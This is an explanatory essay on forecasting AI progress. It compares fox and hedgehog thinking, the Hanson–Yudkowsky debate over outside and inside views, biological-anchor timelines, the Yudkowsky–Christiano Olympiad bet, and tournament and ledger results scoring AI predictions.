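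Karnofsky also argued that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics combine several models and stop any one from dominating. But he said explicitly that he was defending a way of making decisions. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccination charity without deciding how likely space colonization is, whereas a forecaster has to give a number. Forecasters also have less need to limit the influence of extreme claims, because no probability can exceed 100%, so a perspective with a tenth of the weight in an average can move the result by at most ten percentage points.

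Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking. He credited it with generating new ideas and the deep understanding that lets people predict well in "radically unfamiliar contexts". He had resisted some arguments about global catastrophes until he learned how much research had gone into them.

In Karnofsky's experience, sequence thinkers ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it better, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable beliefs and improve less. Tetlock's hedgehogs, however, forecast worst in the fields they knew best. Karnofsky relied on impressions rather than scores, but he also said that sequence thinkers have to keep testing and challenging their own understanding, which those hedgehogs mostly failed to do.

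### When five cues are really one

Karnofsky credited a former colleague, Jonah Sinick, with a related distinction between many weak arguments and one relatively strong one. Many weak arguments can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent.

A hypothetical forecaster starts with even odds that AI will match human abilities by a certain date. She then finds five cues, each twice as likely to appear if AI will meet that date as if it won't. If the cues are independent, each one doubles the odds, so together they raise them from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%. If all five repeat one source, the odds double only once, to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

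| Independent sources behind the five cues | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4:1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8:1 | 89% |
| 4 | 16:1 | 94% |
| 5 | 32:1 | 97% |

The fox's cues might be a survey of AI researchers, a magazine article, a betting price, a company's investment plan and a famous scientist's change of mind. The people behind all five may have been impressed by the same chart of computing costs, even though the cues look varied.

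Miscounting the sources worsens her expected Brier score. If the right answer is 67% and she says 97%, her expected score is 0.31 instead of 0.22, worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50%. If the cues are independent and the right answer is 97%, but she says 67%, her expected score is 0.12 instead of 0.03. Both mistakes add 0.09 to her expected score, so a fox who collects many cues about AI also has to find out where each one came from.

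### Hanson's four transitions

Hanson argued for relying on the past in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He borrowed a distinction that psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in 1993. Someone taking an inside view of a project thinks about its plan, its obstacles and how events might unfold, while someone taking an outside view looks up what happened in similar cases. Hanson thought that most writing about advanced AI took an inside view, and that people forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details.

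For his own outside view, he counted perhaps four occasions when growth had suddenly become much faster: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The pattern suggested to him that another jump was due within roughly a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in a week to a month. He also thought that the advantage to early adopters had shrunk with each transition, so he expected only moderate inequality from the next one and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

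His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought such a takeover quite possible. During their debate that November, Hanson (2008) wrote in *Setting the Stage* that they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Yudkowsky later listed the doubling times behind Hanson's projection: 34 million years for animal brains, 230,000 years for human hunters, 860 years for farmers and about 15 years for the modern economy. By those figures, growth sped up about 150-fold, then 270-fold, then 57-fold. Another jump in that range would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, a little slower than Hanson's forecast. Three ratios are very little data, and the series switches from the size of brains to the number of people to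 the size of the economy.

A single favored reference class can therefore work much like a hedgehog's one big idea. Using a pattern from history does not make someone a fox if they extend that one pattern from the origin of brains to the future of AI and treat objections as excuses. Hanson was more careful. He put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He also consulted the opinions of longtime AI researchers, projections for copying human brains in software, and economists' theories of growth.

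Those theories mattered to Hanson because many researchers had tested them on many events. He wrote that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own devising, which few other analysts had adopted. Hanson has kept to this objection, and in *Vet Abstractions* he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

### Yudkowsky on trends and their causes

In *The Weak Inside View*, his side of the same exchange, Yudkowsky accepted outside views for some problems. He argued that when a problem resembles many earlier ones, such as finishing a project on time, people do better to assume the usual outcome. Engineers who can predict every part precisely can instead calculate a result that has never occurred, such as the path of the first moon rocket. When the underlying causes change, he thought both methods fail. The best anyone can do then is think through the causes and draw loose conclusions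 about direction, and only where the support strongly favors one side.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. That trend was produced by human engineers who all thought at roughly the same speed. He accepted extending it from 2008 to 2015, while humans were still doing the research. But if minds running a million times faster took over, he thought progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much.

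This is a conditional forecast of the kind Cochrane defended, and it is just as hard to score. Even if the condition comes true, people could easily disagree about whether progress did "speed up". Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't easily think of a historical case in which extending a trend had clashed with reasoning about its causes, so he had no track record to offer for his preferred method.

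Hanson doubted that the line between trends and causes was so clear. In a comment on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), he wrote that a similarity may look superficial to one person and causal to another who knows different concepts. An economist, for example, might think that farming and industry sped up growth for related reasons.

### Choosing the reference class

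Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The evidence for outside views came largely from experiments on everyday plans. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week early, while those who simply gave a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they usually did.

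A student's last few essays are good evidence about the next one because they resemble it as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many earlier draws. He did not think the origin of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI were draws from the same barrel, and he considered it a mistake to use results about homework as a reason to stop considering other arguments about AI.

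He called the resulting quarrel "reference class tennis", because each side could answer the other with a different set of cases:

| Comparison | Proposed by | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | Hanson | Much faster growth, spread across the economy |
| The origin of life, and of human design | Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | A change that makes cautious forecasts look absurd |
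| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | A commenter called taw | Nothing much, because such beliefs have always failed |

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that the right comparison was obvious. Yudkowsky suspected that people often reach a conclusion using an inside view and then look for a reference class to support it.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that his case went well beyond projecting one more jump. He also thought that inside and outside views formed a continuum, and that people should ask how well grounded their concepts are and how those concepts have performed before. Yudkowsky agreed with much of this, but not that Hanson's reference class should be preferred because it used more familiar concepts.

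The same exchange continued in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They pointed to dangers that people had wrongly played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review* (2025) answered with disasters that people had wrongly predicted, from Malthus's population crisis to the Y2K computer bug, but conceded that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Both lists contain real examples, but to get a base rate from them, a reader would first have to decide which cases to include and how to count the forgotten ones.

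### Brains as a yardstick

Yudkowsky made his longest argument against a particular set of cues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities. He wrote the essay as a series of imaginary conversations, so his opponents make only the points he gave them.

Yudkowsky first argues against the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, when he expected human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his estimate. Yudkowsky objects that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first of these.

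Yudkowsky tests the reasoning by applying it to electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about that difference.

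Another character, Humbali, insists on keeping Moravec's number as a base rate, as a good superforecaster would. Yudkowsky replies that Humbali has misunderstood what superforecasters do, because one thing can provide a base rate for another only if the two are sufficiently alike. He objects only to Humbali's use of the forecasting research.

The last opponent is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In 2020, its researcher Ajeya Cotra used several biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to a brain, then projected when that much would be affordable. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results for "transformative AI" as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

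Cotra's report looks foxlike because it uses several methods and gives a wide range of dates. Yudkowsky answers that doing "a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways" doesn't help. This is the same problem as the five cues with one source. If all the estimates assume that AI will use computation in a way that today's methods reveal, averaging them can cancel their separate errors but not an error in that shared assumption.

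Yudkowsky also argues that the direction of the shared error is predictable. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely forget them, so an estimate based on current methods will probably be too high. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. That seemed to Yudkowsky to imply that someone with only the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing power could match anything AI did in 2021, which he thought absurd. His imaginary Open Philanthropy denies that the model implies this, but he leaves its explanation blank because he could not predict it. The argument is unfinished, but readers can still check whether a steady halving rate adequately represents the invention of entirely new methods.

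Yudkowsky offers no date of his own in the essay and says that timing is "just plain hard". Tetlock's hedgehogs extended their theories confidently to question after question, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a good futurist should pick out a few unusually predictable things and not try to predict the rest. He is very confident about those few, one of which is that people could build a mind as capable as a human's with less computation than a brain uses. Although he argues from a deep model, he supports this claim with several kinds of evidence, including that neurons are slow and noisy and that biology is inefficient.

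### What Tetlock's evidence covers

Daniel Kokotajlo had written a long summary of *Superforecasting* and urged people to use the outside view far more. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), which the Center on Long-Term Risk published, he recommended dropping the phrase. Someone had told him that because nobody had ever seen AI take off, any attempt to understand it had to use the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there were many past takeoffs to study.

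As far as Kokotajlo could tell, "outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which means using a base rate. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed other things people now called the outside view, including extending trends, mixing several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. His list of inside views was just as mixed. Cotra's model of AI timelines was on both lists. He thought it could count as an inside view compared with extending a trend in economic output, but as an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

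He objected first that a listener can't tell from the label alone how someone reached a judgment. Someone who says that "on the outside view" AGI is unlikely to arrive soon may have a dataset of past technologies or only a feeling that the idea is weird.

Kokotajlo also objected to a method he had sometimes used himself, in which people apply some outside-view methods, add inside-view ones if they feel expert enough, and combine the results using intuitive weights. He wrote that this was neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments. He may overstate the difference, because Good Judgment's advice also mixes several perspectives. But that advice starts with a base rate, which is a counted frequency, while every part of the method Kokotajlo describes can be a guess.

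His last objection was that people trust methods with little evidence behind them because they associate them with reference classes, which have a good reputation. For example, someone who thinks AI enthusiasts are biased toward early dates might push her own forecast later. The original research showed that people can correct a bias by looking at past cases, but not that they can do so by choosing an adjustment that feels right, especially if they consider only one of the biases that might affect them.

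Tetlock's studies and the later tournaments support some of these methods much better than others:

| Method | Example about AI | Evidence from political forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Hanson's growth transitions | Mixed: recent base rates did worse than chance in Tetlock's study, but tournament forecasters who cited comparable cases did better |
| Trend line | Extending the growth of computing power | Simple extrapolation beat the average fox |
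| Several methods combined | Averaging a model, a survey and a trend | Indirect: foxes beat hedgehogs |
| Deference to a group | Adopting the median of an expert survey | Averages beat most of the people in them |
| Loose analogy | Treating AI as a new intelligent species | No separate test |
| Distrust of strange claims | Discounting what sounds like science fiction | Indirect: experts expected too much change |
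| Correction by feel | Doubling an estimate because things take longer than expected | No separate test |

The evidence for even the better-supported methods comes from questions about elections, growth and governments, where forecasters usually had comparable cases or a recent trend. Forecasters who compare AI to a new species have neither. Yudkowsky pointed out to Kokotajlo that people sometimes call an analogy a reference class when its cases are too few or too loosely related to form one.

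Kokotajlo thought every method on both lists was appropriate in some situation, and asked only that people name the one they were using. He estimated that perhaps 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. That figure is only an impression, but his argument does not depend on it.

### How far to trust the model

In Karnofsky's account, a cluster thinker can use a highly complex model as one of their perspectives. Kokotajlo gives the example of a person who finds a model compelling but assigns it only 50% weight "to stay foxy". A fox can thus use the same deep model as a hedgehog while allowing that it may be wrong.

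In another invented case, a model of AI development gives a 90% chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by a certain year. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is sound. If it isn't, her other evidence suggests a 10% chance. Her forecast is then:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%

The 10% must be her estimate assuming the model is wrong. If she had already factored the model into that figure, she would be counting the model twice.

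| Trust in the model | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 80% | 74% |

Two people who accept the same model and the same other evidence can therefore disagree by almost 50 points. The details of the model matter much less than how much the forecaster trusts it. Refining the model so that its answer rises from 90% to 95% raises the forecast by only two points, from 42% to 44%, while increasing the forecaster's trust from 40% to 60% raises it by sixteen.

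Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about this kind of trust. Hanson gives little weight to concepts that few other people have tested. Yudkowsky would also question the 10%, because a number from an unsuitable reference class is not a safe fallback. He has little patience with people who ask "what if you're wrong?" about every claim, since knowing a subject well may justify more confidence.

Karnofsky did not give an argument much weight just because he could find no flaw in it. He wanted to know whether his view would stay the same if he learned more, and whether quite different lines of reasoning led to the same conclusion. Making progress this way takes detailed work on the model itself. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar point about crowd forecasts. In a remark quoted in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, he said that AI safety most needs deep research into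 specific topics rather than "shallow guesses".

The results of early predictions can also change how much the forecaster should trust a model. She might find a milestone due next year that AI has an 80% chance of reaching if the model is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. If AI reaches the milestone, her trust should rise from 40% to 73% by Bayes' theorem, and her forecast about office jobs from 42% to 68%. If AI misses it, her trust should fall to 14% and her forecast to 21%.

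Yudkowsky likewise recommends that people with conflicting models look for a test on which their predictions differ. But he expects useful models of AGI timing to emerge only when AGI is quite close and people begin to guess correctly how someone will build it. If he is right, forecasters who want to decide sooner how much to trust a model will need other evidence, such as the track record of similar models.

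## How far the finding carries over to forecasts about AI

Tetlock could ask the same question about many countries, and he knew most of the answers within a few years. The question of whether AI will take over most office work by 2040 can't be repeated that way or checked that soon. Narrower questions about AI, such as what the best score on a particular test will be next December, seem more like his.

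| | Tetlock's main questions | AI test scores and revenue | AI's largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Many countries, many years | New figures every few months, for one technology | Once, if at all |
| Base rates | Usually countable | A few years of data | No agreed comparison |
| Conditions | Mostly steady, with breaks such as the Soviet collapse | Changing fast | AI itself may change them |
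| Horizon | Up to about five years | Mostly one to eight years | Decades |
| Scored yet | Yes | Partly | No |

The middle column is the closest match, but "more of the same" means something different on AI tests than in politics. In politics it usually means that the government survives and the border stays where it is. Tetlock's hedgehogs scored badly largely because they were too sure of change, so it helped to distrust dramatic stories. On AI tests, more of the same means that scores keep climbing steeply. Someone who distrusts dramatic stories may predict a slower rise than the trend implies and end up too low.

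Forecasts in the last column are hard to score even after the date has passed. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. It also lists a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. To grade that one, someone has to decide whether a brief test would count and then find the records. Predictions of AGI are closer to the satellite forecast, because someone has to decide what would count as AGI.

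Surveys of AI researchers are no substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. The researchers' median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey, when 2047 was 24 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or were repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

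### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock asked experts a few long-range questions in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his main study. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the 25 years had passed, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

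The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear possibilities and 23% of the possible border changes happened. The researchers counted people as experts if the subject was central to their professional work. The Brier scores below are averages across all three horizons.

| | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters |
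|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not forecasts about borders. Almost all of the nuclear experts' advantage was in discrimination (0.046 against 0.023 for non-experts), meaning that they were better at telling Pakistan and North Korea from the countries that never tested a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that building a bomb rests on well-defined science, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a region will break away. They also suspect that the experts' forecasts could be reproduced from the answers to a few questions: whether a country has a weapons program, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions stop it. These questions would be a short list of cues of the kind Dawes recommended.

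The researchers lacked the resources to measure thinking style in this part of the project, so no one knows whether foxes did better, and Tetlock's main finding remains untested on forecasts 10 or 25 years ahead.

The 1997 group answered questions about two large theories, and one result bears on AI. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was robust gave lower odds of nuclear war than those who thought it fragile. No war came, so the first group scored better on that question, with a correlation of 0.51. A war would have reversed much of this. The nuclear experts also rated the risk lower than the others did, and if war had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score on the question would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for everyone else. When a theory mostly concerns a single enormous event, its believers' scores depend on whether that event happens to occur.

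People are also bad at the arithmetic that long-range forecasts require. A constant risk of 10% every five years amounts to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25, because the chance of escaping it is multiplied by 0.9 each period. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance in the next five years may also raise her later estimates too little, unless she has a reason to think the chance will fall in later periods.

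The sample was tiny and the questions were fairly easy. Both specialists and generalists scored at least 0.89 for discrimination on the nuclear questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion text, attributes such figures to both easy questions and unusually gifted professionals. Tetlock and colleagues also describe the period studied as placid, a description few people would apply to AI since 2022.

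### A disagreement about the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance, which Christiano later treated as 16%.

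AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, during the last year of the forecast period. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that an AI from Google DeepMind solved five problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, noted that an OpenAI model had the same score and had also failed only on the sixth problem. Christiano confirmed that the prediction market on the question should resolve to yes.

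Yudkowsky was closer, but neither man did well. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Since Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, an observer who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano worked out this update in advance. If no AI had won gold, the same observer should have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to one.

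Yudkowsky was the less confident of the two on this question, so the result is hard to count as a win for a hedgehog, even though he argues from a deep model and Christiano liked to extend trends. Christiano wrote that the forecast was mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that there was practically no trend to extend. He also said that a gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and a sign that his own error bars were too narrow.

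Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds. Tetlock's hedgehogs seldom said in advance what might change their forecasts.

One reader of the post put the chance of gold at 30% and, when asked why, offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. The prediction market stood at 58% until another reader, who thought that was too high, bet it down to 40%. Both market prices were better forecasts than either expert's, but the market was new and had few traders, so this is weak evidence.

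Yudkowsky and Christiano would have learned more from twenty such questions. They looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could take the bold side. They found none that were both clear and due to resolve before "the end of days", as Christiano put it.

### Superforecasters and experts on AI

A larger comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025 the organizers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had assigned to things AI went on to achieve.

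| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although they too were surprised. In these examples, they expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

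Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. That agrees with Tetlock's original study, in which simple extrapolation beat the average fox.

Superforecasters also showed little of the readiness to revise for which they are known. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much, even though participants had four months to argue and an incentive to share their best points. If stubbornness is a mark of the hedgehog, both groups were hedgehog-like about AI's long-run danger. The scores can't yet show which side should have given way, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs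 about risks by 2100.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off and that AI experts had done somewhat better. He found that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and they were off by a little. Some of his comparisons are below.

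| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
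| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd is useful on thinking style because he explained his own mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, so he often forecast something halfway between, as a fox would. Those forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but choosing the midpoint may still have been reasonable. If the two trends had seemed equally likely, the midpoint would have had the smallest expected squared error.

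His other mistakes had little to do with being a fox. He had treated test scores as if they rose by equal numbers of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% was as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, by the end of 2027. His causal theory was that problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than problems that need a new idea.

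The experts on a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute made similar errors. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially with one, by 2040. Superforecasters mostly agreed but expected slightly less progress. Forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy.

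Todd's "almost everyone" is too sweeping for forecasts over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%, and the best score was 72.6%. The one clear miss was a hacking test, where the forecasters were 20 points too low. People forecast AI fairly well when they can see a recent trend and are looking only a year ahead.

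The boldest detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, erred the other way by predicting faster progress than occurred. This scenario, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, told one story about AI's progress from 2025 through 2027, with numbers attached. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Todd, who put the pace at 70% to 90%, ranked the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. However, its revenue forecast for the leading company was too low. It predicted $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

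### Why the winners do not settle the question of style

People who believed that more computing power and data would keep making AI more capable forecast well in these years. Many of them explain AI's progress through that one idea and extend it confidently, as hedgehogs do. Their success does not show that hedgehogs forecast AI better than foxes.

Nobody gave these forecasters Tetlock's questionnaire or anything like it. The tournament compared experts with superforecasters, and Todd compared occupations. A company head who predicts rapid progress may have one big idea, or may have seen unreleased models and weighed many kinds of evidence. Superforecasters are an unreliable stand-in for foxes, because the Good Judgment Project chose them for accuracy rather than thinking style.

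The questions are also far from independent. If AI advances faster than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and reading all tend to come in high together, and so does revenue. When the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r* with each other, their average is about as informative as this many separate questions:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. A person who always answered "faster than you think" would have looked like an excellent forecaster on every AI question in the tables above, but a poor one on hydrogen.

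AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows twelve prominent predictions, of which five had come due by August 2026. Only the Olympiad gold forecast came true on time. The four confident forecasts that failed were Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger picks the most prominent claims, so this one-in-five success rate can't be used to estimate how often confident forecasters are right in general.

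This seems to contradict Todd, who thought company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. They differ partly because a prediction that comes true ten months late is a miss in the ledger, whereas Todd says that someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Tetlock's experts asked for the same leniency when they said they had merely been early, but Todd's version is more defensible because it limits how late a prediction can come true.

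Confident skeptics have also been wrong. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a prediction about AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but that kind of progress followed. Some forecasts based on the idea that computing power drives AI have failed too, such as Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by about 2010.

A hypothetical case shows how much it matters which forecasters are counted. Ten hedgehogs each give a 90% chance to a different one of ten possible futures, and a fox gives 10% to each. Exactly one of the futures happens.

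| | Brier score on the future that arrived | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The hedgehog who backed it | 0.01 | – |
| All ten hedgehogs, each on their own favorite | – | 0.73 |
| The fox | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Before an event, nobody knows which hedgehog will turn out to be right. Afterwards, the most accurate forecaster will be a hedgehog, who will seem to have seen the future clearly while the fox hesitated.

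### Scoring what AI forecasters write

Researchers could learn about thinking style from the explanations people give with their forecasts. The first three surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected 1.7 million words of such explanations. Murphy and colleagues analyzed them for the reasons people expected fast or slow progress, but did not score them for signs of fox or hedgehog thinking. Nobody seems to have done so since.

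The panel's written rationales are good enough to try measuring thinking style with a language model, as Karvetski and his coauthors did for the Good Judgment Project. The panel's experts wrote an average of 92 words per rationale, while half of the Good Judgment rationales had no more than 35. A few longer examples are also public. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel member explains his estimates about Millennium problems and self-driving cars.

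Superforecasters' rationales might look more foxlike than experts' simply because they tend to be longer. On the panel, 47% of superforecasters' rationales exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. A fair comparison would match rationales of similar length.

If researchers chose the scoring weights by checking which rationales went with accurate AI forecasts, they would probably reward any rationale that sounded like belief in rapid progress, whatever its thinking style. They could avoid this by setting the weights on political questions and then applying them unchanged to AI.

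Some researchers already analyze AI systems' forecasts this way. Bosse (2026) describes a set of 1,417 questions about past events, which AI agents answer using a fixed archive of 15 million documents while recording their reasoning. The research team built a forecaster whose Brier score was 0.011 better than that of any single leading agent. It differed mainly in looking for its own blind spots and considering rare, drastic events, which resembles the self-criticism that Tetlock and Gardner admire in foxes. This is only one comparison between AI systems, and the result may not hold for people.

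Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but he thinks researchers still have to find out how well they do on unusual ones. His first example is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.
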